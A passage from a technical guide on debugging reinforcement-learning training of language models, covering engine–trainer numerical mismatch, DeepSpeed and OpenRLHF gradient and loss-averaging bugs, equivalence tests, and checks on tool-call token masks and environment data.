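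They then left vLLM unchanged and changed where the trainer rounds. The smallest change kept intermediate results in float32 only when calculating rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode each token's position. vLLM's fused kernel does the same. All four Qwen-family models collapsed under the default settings, and none did with this change. The forward and backward passes took 0.9 to 2.0 per cent longer, compared with 5.3 to 10.9 per cent longer when two other parts of the model were also aligned.

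The change hardly reduced the average mismatch. Ke and colleagues estimated the KL divergence between the engine and the trainer before training, in units of 10⁻⁴ per token:

| Model | Default settings, collapsed | RoPE aligned, stable |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6.54 | 5.10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.45 | 7.19 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 3.76 | 3.42 |

No single threshold separates the two columns. A limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ would accept the 8-billion-parameter configuration that collapsed and reject both smaller models after the repair. NVIDIA's limit of 1.05 would probably accept every configuration in the table. When two distributions are close, the typical log-probability difference is about the square root of twice the KL divergence. The largest value in the table therefore corresponds to a difference of about 0.039, or at most roughly 1.04 on NVIDIA's measure.

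The difference for Qwen3-1.7B is also close to the smallest the measurement can detect. The two values differ by 0.25 × 10⁻⁴. An average of log-probability differences over N tokens has a standard error of about √(2·KL/N), which is 0.24 × 10⁻⁴ for the 2.6 million tokens used. Scoring the same responses under both settings may have cancelled some of this noise, but a quick test on 10,000 tokens would be unlikely to detect the difference.

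Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some parts of a model may affect updates more than errors in others. Their evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics datasets, so aligning RoPE may not be enough for other models or datasets. Mixture-of-experts models need extra care because a small numerical difference can send a token to different experts. *FP8-RL* (2026) addresses this by having the trainer replay the expert choices recorded during generation.

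### Correcting for the mismatch

Another response is to leave both programs unchanged and correct the loss. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed truncated importance sampling after finding tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the trainer a probability of 0 under the same weights. Written as a formula, the capped weight from the previous section is

$$w_t=\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{trainer}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{engine}}(y_t)},\,C\right)$$

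The cap C is often 2. A token with a probability of 0.02 in the engine and 0.9 in the trainer would otherwise have a weight of 45 and could dominate the batch. Capping its weight at 2 prevents this but makes the correction inexact for the tokens with the largest errors. Several trainers, including verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL, have adopted the method. According to *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, it improves ordinary bfloat16 training and preserves performance when the engine uses faster 8-bit arithmetic.

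Li and colleagues tested truncated importance sampling by training Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle. With an 8-bit engine, test accuracy was 26.4 per cent without the correction and 43.2 per cent with it, compared with 46.5 per cent for a bfloat16 engine. Accuracy with the correction was only 20.9 per cent when the engine kept its initial weights throughout. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose engine also kept its initial weights, training began to deviate at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half of the batch. Engineers can watch for this threshold, although it comes from one model and task.

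*Rejection* instead discards tokens or whole responses whose mismatch exceeds a limit. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a version for whole responses after four GRPO runs of Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed, including runs with only one update per batch. In the VeXact study, combining capped token weights with rejection of whole responses came closest to the exact engine's results. Rejection worked better when it used the ratio of the trainer's old probabilities to the engine's than when it used the ratio of the current policy's probabilities to the engine's, which also reflects legitimate learning.

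*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with corrections. In its experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, truncating the importance weights of individual tokens was the only variant of importance sampling that prevented a collapse. Most of the other variants delayed the collapse but then failed more completely than the uncorrected run.

Corrections usually add less overhead than an exact engine, but they still take time. With several updates per batch, the trainer has to recompute the old log-probabilities, so it can't save time by bypassing that step. Rejection also wastes the time spent generating the discarded responses. Without an exact engine for comparison, choosing the limits is largely trial and error.

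### Controlling the mismatch through the learning rate

Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch depends on how training proceeds as well as on numerical precision. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, their Qwen3-4B-Base run collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch began to rise. A rate of 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch, but a rate that low slows early learning, so they looked for a signal they could use to decide when to reduce the learning rate.

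The learning-rate schedule is timed by response length, which grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. The upper bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length makes the bound nine times larger. The schedule repeatedly halves the learning rate until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. On Qwen3-4B-Base, where the length surged at step 110, halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps stabilized training, while halving it every 250 steps only delayed the collapse. The recommended interval, 1.8 times the step of the surge, is based on two models. The schedule adds no computation to a training step, but it makes later updates smaller.

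In the TRL experiments, by contrast, *raising* the learning rate made the mismatched run train successfully. That run had never started learning because rounding errors hid the small changes in its policy, and larger updates made those changes easier to distinguish from the errors. Zhang and colleagues' model had learned for hundreds of steps before it collapsed. In both cases, changing the learning rate made training work without fixing the disagreement between the programs, so an engineer looking for a bug should keep the rate fixed.

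The studies also conflict on whether float16 solves the problem. Float16 keeps 11 significant binary digits and bfloat16 keeps 8, so float16's rounding errors are about eight times smaller within its range. Dirhoussi and colleagues rank using float16 in both programs as the best fix, which agrees with *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. But Zhang and colleagues' float16 run collapsed much like their bfloat16 run. The TRL test lasted only about 100 steps on a trivial task, so its success is weak evidence about longer runs.

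A third disagreement is whether numerical mismatch grows during training. Li and colleagues separated it from the effect of outdated weights and found it nearly constant, at less than 0.001 per token in log-probability for a bfloat16 engine and about 0.02 for an 8-bit one. Zhang and colleagues saw the mismatch rise, but they measured it over whole responses, so longer responses would increase it even if the error per token stayed the same. Length can't be the full explanation, because response length surged about 200 steps before the mismatch rose. Li and colleagues stopped after 40 steps, too early to see such a late increase.

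The log-probability mismatch can grow early in training. In the TRL experiments, the standard deviation of the difference between float32 and bfloat16 log-probabilities rose from 0.043 to 0.244 in 50 steps, and errors on rare tokens were up to 50 times larger than those on common tokens. A parity test that passes at startup should therefore run again on later checkpoints.

### Choosing a tolerance

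If the engine and trainer share batch-invariant kernels and the same model code, the tolerance should be zero. Even a difference in the last bit then means that the two calculations differ somewhere. The test should vary the batch size and response length, because ordinary kernels change their order of addition when these change. It should also run after every change to either program. vLLM's developers warn that their exact-match setup still has two copies of the model code, and that a slight change to either one breaks the match.

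With different kernels, an engineer can only justify a tolerance measured on a trusted configuration, ideally one that has trained stably for as long as the planned run. This takes four steps:

1. Generate and save several batches of responses with the trusted configuration.
2. Score them in the trainer, and record the mean and maximum absolute log-probability difference for each batch.
3. Set the limits slightly above the largest values observed.
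4. After a code change, score the same responses again with the same weights. If the engine has changed, generate new responses of similar number and length as well.

Reusing saved responses removes most of the sampling noise from a comparison of two trainer versions. The limits on log-probability differences apply only to the model, number formats and response lengths used to measure them.

The maximum catches isolated errors that the mean hides, but it has weaknesses of its own. It tends to increase with the number of tokens, so batches should be of similar size. It can also saturate if measured in probabilities, because an ordinary vLLM engine already reached the highest possible value, 1.0, in the VeXact study. A log-probability difference has no such ceiling. The share of tokens with a difference above 0.18 is a useful third statistic, because a ratio of 1.2, the usual upper clip limit,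 corresponds to a log-ratio of 0.18:

```python
m = loss_mask.bool()
t, e = trainer_logp[m], engine_logp[m]
assert t.numel() > 0

if shared_kernels:                  # same model code, batch-invariant
    assert torch.equal(t, e)
else:                               # limits from a trusted configuration
    d = (t - e).abs()
    assert d.isfinite().all()
    assert d.mean() <= limit_mean
    assert d.max() <= limit_max
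    assert (d > 0.18).float().mean() <= limit_share
```

Limits of this kind can catch many ordinary bugs. For instance, returning raw log-probabilities at a temperature of 0.7 shifted the average by 0.030 in the earlier three-token example, about 40 times the largest KL divergence that Ke and colleagues measured. Staying within the limits doesn't guarantee a stable run, because some configurations that collapsed and some that didn't were almost equally far from an exact match.

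## Equivalence tests for gradients and losses in DeepSpeed and OpenRLHF

A trainer can compute every log-probability correctly and still apply the wrong update if it makes a mistake when averaging the loss over tokens, splitting the batch across micro-batches and GPUs, adding up the gradients or passing the result to the optimizer. Two invariants cover these steps. Splitting a batch must not change its gradient beyond rounding error, and the reported loss must equal the average that the algorithm prescribes.

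For a loss averaged over all N tokens of a batch, with micro-batches B₁ to B_K, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac1N\sum_{t\in B_k}\nabla_\theta\ell_t$$

where ℓ_t is the loss on token t. The total is the same for any split, as long as every micro-batch divides by the N of the whole batch and no term goes missing. OpenRLHF divided by the wrong number, and DeepSpeed lost some of the terms. Limozin and colleagues found and measured both bugs in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage before RL in which a model learns to imitate written solutions.

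### Gradients that never reached the optimizer

DeepSpeed is a library for training large models across many GPUs. Stage 1 of its ZeRO optimizer divides Adam's running averages among the GPUs, and stage 2 also divides the gradients. The CPU offloading option moves the running averages to the computer's main memory, which leaves more GPU memory for the model.

With offloading, DeepSpeed also stores the accumulated gradient in main memory between micro-batches. For each new micro-batch, it adds the stored gradient to the new one on the GPU, then copies the sum back. The faulty version made that copy only for the first micro-batch:

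```python
# faulty
if micro_step_id > 0:
    accumulate_gradients()       # add the stored gradient to the new one
else:
    copy_gradients_to_cpu()      # store the result

# repaired
if micro_step_id > 0:
    accumulate_gradients()
copy_gradients_to_cpu()
```

With four micro-batches whose gradients are g₁ to g₄, the two versions give:

| Micro-batch | Faulty: GPU | Faulty: stored | Repaired: GPU and stored |
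|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₁ | g₁ | g₁ |
| 2 | g₁ + g₂ | g₁ | g₁ + g₂ |
| 3 | g₁ + g₃ | g₁ | g₁ + g₂ + g₃ |
| 4 | g₁ + g₄ | g₁ | g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄ |

Limozin and colleagues write that only the first micro-batch's gradient reached the optimizer, but their abstract says that the bug dropped the intermediate ones. DeepSpeed's source code fits the abstract better. After the last micro-batch, it passes the GPU's copy of the gradient to the optimizer. With four micro-batches, that copy would have been g₁ + g₄ in the faulty version, the sum of the first and last gradients. If so, a test with two micro-batches would have missed the bug, so an equivalence test should use at least three.

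The bug came from an attempt to repair gradient accumulation. DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload*, from September 2024, explains that the micro-batch counter ran from 1 to 4 in the first training step and from 0 to 3 in later ones. The change made the numbering consistent and rewrote the conditions for copying and adding gradients, which introduced the new fault. DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, which later repaired the fault, notes that a comment on the 2024 change had already pointed it out.

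The bug affected any program that used ZeRO stage 1 or 2 with an offloaded optimizer and gradient accumulation, including TRL and Llama-Factory, another training library. It could not change the loss at the first step, because DeepSpeed lost the gradients after computing the loss, but the gradient norm was too low from the start. In the example, keeping only two of the four gradients would halve the norm if all four were equal, or lower it by 29 per cent if they were equally long but at right angles to each other.

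### An average of averages

OpenRLHF had a bug in how it averaged the loss. Each GPU calculated the mean loss over its own response tokens, and the distributed optimizer then averaged the gradients across GPUs. Gradient accumulation combined mini-batches in the same way. Suppose one part of the batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 1, and the other has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2. The average over tokens is (10 × 1 + 90 × 2)/100 = 1.9, but the average of the two means is 1.5. Averaging the means gives each token in the small part nine times the weight of a token in the large part, which changes the gradient's direction as well as its length.

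To fix this, each GPU needs the total token count across all GPUs. In Limozin and colleagues' pseudocode, the GPUs add up their token counts to get N. Each GPU then divides its summed loss by N and multiplies the result by the number of GPUs to cancel the optimizer's later averaging. With the two parts on two GPUs, the scaled losses are 2 × 10/100 = 0.2 and 2 × 180/100 = 3.6, and their average is 1.9.

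Limozin and colleagues trace the bug to pretraining code. In pretraining, the program packs text so that every GPU has the same number of tokens, which makes the two averages equal. In fine-tuning, responses vary in length, so the averages differ at almost every step. Llama-Factory and early versions of verl had the same bug. Verl's developers fixed it in November 2025, so anyone who compared OpenRLHF's losses with verl's before then would have compared two programs that shared the bug.

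The error occurs in RL trainers too. justinvyu (2026), in *[skyrl-train] Implement loss reduction via advantage normalization and fix token_mean reduction strategy*, reports that SkyRL's `token_mean` option averaged the loss over the tokens in each micro-batch and then across micro-batches. This can distort the balance between rewarded and penalized responses. Suppose one micro-batch holds a correct response of 10 tokens with an advantage of 1, and another holds a wrong response of 90 tokens with an advantage of −1. The trainer then reinforces each token of the correct response nine times as strongly as it discourages each token of the wrong one.

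### What each bug cost

To separate the two effects, Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They ran four versions of OpenRLHF and compared them with verl, which has its own implementation of SFT and uses PyTorch's FSDP instead of DeepSpeed. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, with the standard deviation over three random seeds:

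| Version | Mean training loss | Variability of loss | Gradient norm | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF, both bugs | Shifted | High | Too low | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | Shifted | Reduced | Too low | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | Matches verl | High | Matches verl | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | Matches verl | Low | Matches verl | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| verl | Reference | Low | Reference | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

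The optimizer bug accounts for most of the gap. The evidence that the averaging bug lowered scores is weaker. Fixing only the averaging bug added 0.8 points, but with three seeds the standard error of that difference is about 0.7. Fixing it after the optimizer bug added 0.6 points, with a standard error of about 0.3.

The faulty average makes the loss curve noisier because a part with few tokens has a noisy mean, and that mean gets as much weight as any other. If token losses vary independently, the variance of the faulty average in the 10-and-90 example is (1/10 + 1/90)/4 = 0.028 times that of a single token's loss, compared with 0.010 for the correct average. An engineer who looked only at OpenRLHF's jagged curve could easily have blamed the data.

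OpenRLHF lacked an outside reference, and verl provided one. But a difference between the two frameworks doesn't identify the cause, because almost everything in them differs. The DeepSpeed repair therefore includes a narrower comparison with the same OpenRLHF run, keeping the optimizer on the GPU. That run's gradient norms matched those of both verl and the repaired offloading code, so the fault had to be in the offloading.

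### The comparisons built on the faulty baseline

Several research groups had proposed mixed-policy methods, which blend SFT and RL in a single stage, and reported that these beat SFT followed by RL. The methods ran in verl, without DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug lowered only the SFT baselines' scores. One method, LUFFY, was compared with a baseline trained in OpenRLHF, and the paper on another, Prefix-RFT, reused LUFFY's baselines.

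With a correct baseline, the ranking reversed, and SFT followed by RL outscored the mixed-policy methods. On six mathematics benchmarks, SFT followed by RL scored 57.0, SFT alone scored 52.2, and the best published mixed-policy method, SRFT, scored 53.2. On Llama-3.1-8B, SFT followed by RL scored 43.7 and the best mixed-policy method scored 21.5. Earlier papers had given Llama a simplified prompt because it reportedly could not follow the full one. It followed the full prompt after correct SFT, so the bugs may have caused that apparent limitation too.

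The bugs do not explain every weak baseline. SRFT's baseline used a learning rate ten times lower than the others, and the groups behind two other methods did not publish enough detail to confirm that the bugs affected them. SRFT also kept its lead on benchmarks outside mathematics, scoring 62.5 against 59.9. Limozin and colleagues conclude that the published comparisons are invalid, but add that a mixed-policy stage might still help a model already trained with correct SFT.

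All five scores in the table above measure damage to SFT. The averaging bug was also present in LUFFY's RL code and in both stages of ReLIFT, a method that alternates between SFT and RL. Limozin and colleagues fixed the bug in both methods before reproducing them, but did not measure its effect on RL separately. The optimizer bug would also affect an RL trainer that used the same DeepSpeed settings, but nobody has reported how large the effect would be.

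### Why Adam can hide a gradient that is too small

Adam divides each gradient by a measure of its usual size, so it can cancel an error that makes every gradient too small by the same factor. For each weight, it keeps a running average of the gradient g and another of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad \Delta\theta_t=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

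Here η is the learning rate, and the hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. If a bug multiplies every gradient by a constant c, it multiplies m by c and v by c². The update becomes

$$\Delta\theta_t=-\eta\,\frac{c\,\hat m_t}{c\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon/c}$$

The error remains only in the last term, and ε is usually 10⁻⁸. A gradient with a norm of 1 over 7 billion weights has a typical value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per weight. If every gradient is a quarter of its correct size, the update is only about 0.25 per cent too small, so the learning curve looks the same.

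A large enough error does get through. DeepSpeed's *Fix bf16 gradient norm divergence with ZeRO stage 0* describes a bug that divided gradients by 65,536. In float16 training, programs multiply the loss by such a number to keep small gradients from rounding to zero, then divide the gradients by it afterwards. With bfloat16, DeepSpeed skipped the multiplication but not the division. In Adam, this would raise the last term to 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 55 times the typical gradient, and shrink updates to about 2 per cent of their proper size. The model would still learn, but very slowly. (The same settings also triggered a second bug, which failed to clear old gradients between steps.)

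If Adam receives gradients from only two of eight micro-batches, it corrects for the lower norm but can't compensate for the missing examples, so the gradient is noisier. This is probably why the DeepSpeed bug did so much damage, although Limozin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A test on the updated weights can therefore miss a scaling error that a test on the gradients would catch. DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step* fixed a related bug, in which the optimizer received only the last of several gradients. Its regression test compares the weights with those from a run without offloading. At a learning rate of 0.001, the largest difference was 0.002 before the fix and 7.45 × 10⁻⁹ after it. Adam's first update moves nearly every weight up or down by the learning rate, so a difference of 0.002 would result if the faulty run moved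 some weight the wrong way. If the bug had only halved every gradient, the weights would have been almost identical.

The logged gradient norm is not a safe substitute for the gradients. DeepSpeed's *Fix: Update grad norm calculation for CPU offload* describes a case where a program clipped the gradients, but DeepSpeed still reported the norm from before clipping.

### Bugs and deliberate averaging rules

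Averaging over all tokens is only one of the three legitimate rules from the first section. PyTorch's RL library offers it as `token_mean`, next to `prompt_mean`, which averages by response. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, divides by a constant so that a response's length doesn't affect the weight of its tokens. Swift's *Loss Types* documents such a rule, which divides by the number of responses times the maximum response length.

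The value of the loss can't always distinguish a rule from a bug. Suppose the 10 tokens and the 90 tokens of the earlier example are two responses, and the maximum length is 100:

| Averaging rule | Both responses in one micro-batch | One response in each micro-batch |
|---|---|---|
| Over all tokens | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Within each response, then across responses | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Divided by a fixed length | 0.95 | 0.95 |
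| Within each micro-batch, then across micro-batches | 1.9 | 1.5 |

A result of 1.5 is correct under the second rule and wrong under the first. Only the last row changes with the split, so it is a bug whichever algorithm the trainer is meant to implement. Micro-batch size is normally set to fit a batch into memory, and changing it should not change what the model learns. Because the faulty averaging made learning depend on micro-batch size, settings tuned under it may work less well after the repair. justinvyu kept the old behaviour in SkyRL as `token_mean_legacy` in case performance got worse.

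Averaging by response still requires a count over the whole batch, because micro-batches can hold different numbers of responses. NVIDIA's *Loss functions in NeMo RL* explains that each loss function specifies whether it averages over tokens or responses, and that the trainer passes it the corresponding total for the whole batch.

### A test for each invariant

The gradient test runs the same batch with several splits and compares the results:

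```python
torch.manual_seed(0)
model = torch.nn.Linear(8, 5).double()
x = torch.randn(8, 12, 8).double()            # 8 responses, 12 positions
target = torch.randint(5, (8, 12))
length = torch.tensor([1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 12])
mask = torch.arange(12) < length[:, None]

def gradient(n_micro):
    model.zero_grad()
    trainer_backward(model, x, target, mask, n_micro)
    return torch.cat([p.grad.flatten() for p in model.parameters()])

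whole = gradient(1)
assert whole.norm() > 0
for n in (2, 4, 8):
    torch.testing.assert_close(gradient(n), whole)
```

`trainer_backward` stands for the trainer's own code for splitting the batch and accumulating gradients. The two halves have different token counts, 11 and 39, because with equal counts the test would miss a trainer that wrongly averages the two halves' averages. 64-bit numbers keep rounding errors far below the tolerance.

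With DeepSpeed, the test has to read the gradient that the optimizer receives, which may differ from the one in `p.grad`. DeepSpeed provides `safe_get_full_grad` for this. The engineer should also turn dropout off and calculate GRPO's advantages before splitting the batch, so that each advantage is calculated from a full group. The invariant doesn't hold for some auxiliary losses. For example, mixture-of-experts models often have a term that balances the load between experts, and its value depends on the split if the trainer computes it separately for each micro-batch.

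The loss test uses invented per-token losses with a known average:

```python
parts = [torch.full((10,), 1.0), torch.full((90,), 2.0)]
reported = trainer_reported_loss(parts)       # one micro-batch or GPU per part
torch.testing.assert_close(reported, torch.tensor(1.9))
```

For a trainer with a different averaging rule, the table above gives the expected value. Made-up losses work better here than real GRPO losses, which can be close to zero.

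The wrong answer is often a clue to the cause. An average of averages gives 1.5, and a trainer that adds the two means without dividing gives 3.0. A result of 3.8 on two GPUs suggests that the trainer has multiplied by the number of GPUs one extra time. An early version of justinvyu's change would have made this error, because it multiplied the loss by the number of GPUs, as the gradient calculation required, but also logged the multiplied value. An automated code reviewer noticed the error, and justinvyu corrected it. The gradient test could not have caught it because the gradients were correct.

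NVIDIA's guide includes a similar loss test, which uses one response of 10 tokens and one of 6. The test compares the loss of the whole batch with the sum of the two micro-batch losses. It adds up the losses itself and never calls the optimizer, so it checks the loss function but would not detect a bug like DeepSpeed's.

### Repeating the gradient test across GPUs

Some faults appear only with several GPUs. DeepSpeed's *Fix BF16_Optimizer last-microbatch grad leak under ZeRO-1* describes a bug in which the GPUs averaged their gradients before adding the last micro-batch. Each GPU then added its own gradient from that micro-batch to the shared average, so the totals differed across GPUs.

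The accompanying script tests the invariant that, after the GPUs average their gradients, any full copies they hold are identical. On two GPUs with four micro-batches, the gradient norms were 0.2206 and 0.2123 with the bug, and both were 0.1942 after the repair. Different gradients can have the same norm, so a stricter test would compare the gradients themselves.

Users might notice such a bug only when they change the micro-batch size. The developers trained a small model for 10 steps with 64 examples per step, split into either 16 or 4 micro-batches per GPU. The final losses of the two runs differed by 0.103 with the bug and by 0.0002 after the repair. At step 5 with the bug, one run's gradient norm was 17.0 and the other's was 1.35. In May 2024, a DeepSpeed user had also reported that different settings with the same total batch size gave different losses and gradient norms. The offloading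 bug could not have caused this, because the report came before the September change.

### Comparing one step across frameworks

An equivalence test within one trainer misses errors that every split shares, such as a gradient that is always too small. Comparing the trainer with a second framework can expose these errors, as a comparison with verl did for OpenRLHF, and doesn't require a full training run. The comparison can use a much tighter tolerance at the first step, because even correct runs drift apart after a few updates. In DeepSpeed's repaired runs, the gradient norms were 8.0613 and 8.0615 at step 1, a difference of 0.002 per cent. By step 5 they were 2.6192 and 2.4634, which differ by 6 per cent.

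Both frameworks need the same starting weights, token IDs and masks. An RL comparison also needs saved responses, advantages and old log-probabilities. The engineer then compares these quantities in order:

1. The number of tokens in the loss. A difference points to the masks or the data.
2. The loss. If the token counts match but the losses don't, the engineer should check the log-probabilities first, then the loss formula and averaging.
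3. The gradient of each weight matrix, before clipping. If the losses match but the gradients don't, the fault is probably in differentiation or accumulation.
4. The weights after one update. A difference that first appears here comes from clipping, the learning rate or the optimizer.

The ratio of the two gradients' norms and the cosine of the angle between them help narrow down the cause of a mismatch. A scaling error changes the ratio but leaves the cosine at 1, because the gradients still point the same way. Dropped micro-batches and wrong averaging usually change both. Frameworks may name or combine weight matrices differently, so the engineer has to match them up first or use a tool that compares tensors automatically.

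## Checks on token masks, rewards and episode boundaries

The gradient tests in the previous section don't check the mask, the rewards or the advantages. If a mask includes the wrong tokens, or a response is paired with another response's reward, the trainer computes an exact gradient of the wrong loss. Mask errors are more likely when the model uses tools, because another program then writes part of the text.

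### A loss mask in a tool-using conversation

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), a guide to training models that call tools, gives token IDs for a short exchange with Qwen2.5. The user asks what 2+2 is, the model calls a calculator, the calculator returns 4, and the model answers "4." Joined in order, the pieces make 78 tokens (a real prompt would also describe the calculator):

| Tokens, in order | Number | Origin | Mask |
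|---|---|---|---|
| System message, question, and the header that opens the model's turn | 36 | Prompt | 0 |
| Call to the calculator, ending with an end-of-turn marker | 21 | Model | 1 |
| Opening tags of the tool result | 7 | Template | 0 |
| "4" | 1 | Calculator | 0 |
| Closing tags, and the header of the model's next turn | 10 | Template | 0 |
| "4" | 1 | Model | 1 |
| "." | 1 | Model | 1 |
| End-of-turn marker | 1 | Model | 1 |

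The token "4" has the same ID both times, but its mask is 0 where the calculator produced it and 1 where the model did. The mask therefore depends on the token's source, which the ID alone doesn't show. The headers get a 0 because the program supplies them. The model's end-of-turn markers get a 1 because the model has to learn when to stop. A model card hosted by FriendliAI describes the same mask boundaries for supervised fine-tuning.

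If the mask covered everything after the prompt, 18 of the 42 tokens in the loss would come from the template and the calculator. Rewarding a correct final answer would then train the model to write calculator results itself. If the trainer averaged the loss over each response, it would also divide by 42 instead of 24, which would reduce the weight of each of the model's own tokens by 43 per cent.

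### Mask invariants

Verma's *What Broke & Why* lists assertions for token masks and the failure each one catches. The book is one practitioner's record of runs on one or a few GPUs, so it is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen.

| Invariant | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| The mask is as long as the token sequence | The mask and the tokens come from different templates or tokenizations |
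| The mask contains at least one 1 | The model trains on nothing |
| Tool results have only zeros | The model learns to invent tool results |
| The model's tool calls have ones | The model never learns how to write a call |
| User and system messages have only zeros | The model imitates the prompt |

Verma also recommends reading one decoded conversation with its mask overlaid, and checking that text the model generates freely still parses. The training curve may not reveal the problem, because the loss can fall smoothly while the model learns to invent web pages.

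The first two assertions are weak on their own. A language model doesn't predict the first token of a sequence, so the trainer has log-probabilities for 77 of the 78 tokens and must drop the first entry of the mask to match. If it drops the last entry instead, the lengths still agree and the mask still contains 23 ones, but each applies to the token after the intended one. The loss then includes the marker that opens the tool result and leaves out the "4" in the model's answer.

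The assertions about tool results and tool calls would catch this shift, but only if the test knows where those parts begin and end. If the code that built the mask also supplies the positions, both can contain the same mistake. The rollout engine offers an independent record, because it returns the IDs of the tokens it sampled. Those IDs should be exactly the tokens that the loss includes:

```python
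# one response; `sampled` holds the IDs from the rollout engine, in order
targets = input_ids[1:]               # tokens with a log-probability
assert len(loss_mask) == len(targets)
assert set(loss_mask.tolist()) <= {0, 1}
assert loss_mask.sum() > 0
assert torch.equal(targets[loss_mask.bool()], sampled)
```

The test should run on each response separately, since a batch can contain one empty mask among hundreds of good ones. It should use the tensors that the loss function receives, after any shifting. The last assertion would miss a mask that selected the calculator's "4" instead of the model's, but a mistake that swaps two identical tokens and changes nothing else is unlikely.

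### Conversations that change when a program re-encodes them

The last assertion also catches a fault that the other three miss. The program decodes the sampled tokens into text to see whether the model has called a tool. If it then adds the tool's result to a list of messages and tokenizes the whole list again, the new tokens may differ from the sampled ones, because different token sequences can decode to the same text. For example, a model might sample "he" and "llo" as two tokens, while the tokenizer encodes "hello" as one. The trainer would then compute gradients for a token that the model never sampled.

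Hugging Face recommends keeping the sampled token IDs in a buffer and never re-encoding decoded text. To add a tool's result with the right tags around it, the program renders a dummy conversation through the chat template twice, with and without the result, and appends only the extra tokens. This works if adding a tool result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, a property called *prefix preservation*. In a 12-line test of this property, 18 of 19 families of open models passed. Qwen3 fails because its template inserts an empty reasoning block only before the last assistant message, so the block disappears when another message follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

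The token IDs in Hugging Face's example suggest a smaller error. Qwen2.5's template writes a newline after each end-of-turn marker, but the model stops at the marker. The render without the tool result includes that newline, so subtracting it from the render with the tool result leaves the newline out of the buffer. The rollout engine and the trainer would both process the same altered sequence, so a parity test would pass. Cutting the shorter render right after its last end-of-turn marker keeps the newline in the buffer.

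Some agents deliberately rewrite their history, for instance replacing old turns with a summary when the conversation gets too long. The model's next tokens then depend on a prompt that it never produced. Hugging Face handles this by treating everything up to the last rewrite as prompt, with a mask of zero. The expected list of sampled tokens must then start after the rewrite, and a long conversation may leave only a few hundred tokens to train on.

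### The template that left the mask empty

In supervised fine-tuning on recorded tool conversations, TRL's option `assistant_only_loss=True` is supposed to restrict the loss to the model's own text. It finds this text by looking for a pair of "generation" markers in the chat template, but Qwen3.5's template lacked them. According to Verma, some versions of TRL raised an error, while others returned a mask of zeros and kept training with no tokens in the loss, so the model learned nothing from the data. Verma fixed this by adding the markers around the assistant's text and asserting that the mask is not empty.

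Verma writes that the loss could look plausible during such a run. If every mask were empty, the average loss would be 0/0, or zero in a trainer that guards against that division, so a falling curve suggests that only some examples had empty masks. An assertion that each example's mask is non-empty catches both cases.

Other sources confirm that the markers are missing, but the failure is not always silent. The card on FriendliAI reports that Qwen3.6's template lacks them too, so its developers computed the labels themselves. A reply in the forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* explains that TRL blocked the option altogether for models that also accept images, including Qwen3.5, so users can see the failure. Hugging Face lists repaired templates for both Qwen models in *Chat template utilities*, for TRL 1.7.0, and says that TRL substitutes them automatically. Users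 of unsupported models still have to repair the template by hand.

### Faults between the environment and the trainer

Rewards, tool results and the signal that an episode has ended also reach the trainer from another program. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, measured which checks detect changes to this data on its way to the trainer. They used PPO on four simulated control tasks: a pendulum, two walking or hopping robots, and a robot arm.

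They injected up to 23 faults into the data that crossed the boundary. Some faults set observations, actions or rewards to zero, repeated the previous step's value, substituted a value from a neighbouring environment, or reduced precision. Others halved the action range, added a false episode end or removed a real one, reported one kind of ending as another, or skipped a step and returned a fabricated result. They applied each fault to one value, 1 per cent of values or every value, with three random seeds. In the pendulum runs, they also applied faults to 0.1 and 10 per cent of values.

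The most successful check was a *step ledger*. One wrapper around the environment records each observation it gives, each action it receives and each result it returns. A second wrapper records what the trainer sends and receives, and a program compares the two records step by step. On the pendulum task, the checks caught the following numbers of runs out of 63:

| Check | 1% of values wrong | Every value wrong |
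|---|---|---|
| Return rises by a fixed minimum during training | 3 | 27 |
| Final return within three standard deviations of ten fault-free seeds | 4 | 38 |
| Number, length and return of episodes match a record kept at the environment | 18 | 15 |
| Final weights identical to those of a fault-free run | 63 | 63 |
| Step ledger | 63 | 63 |

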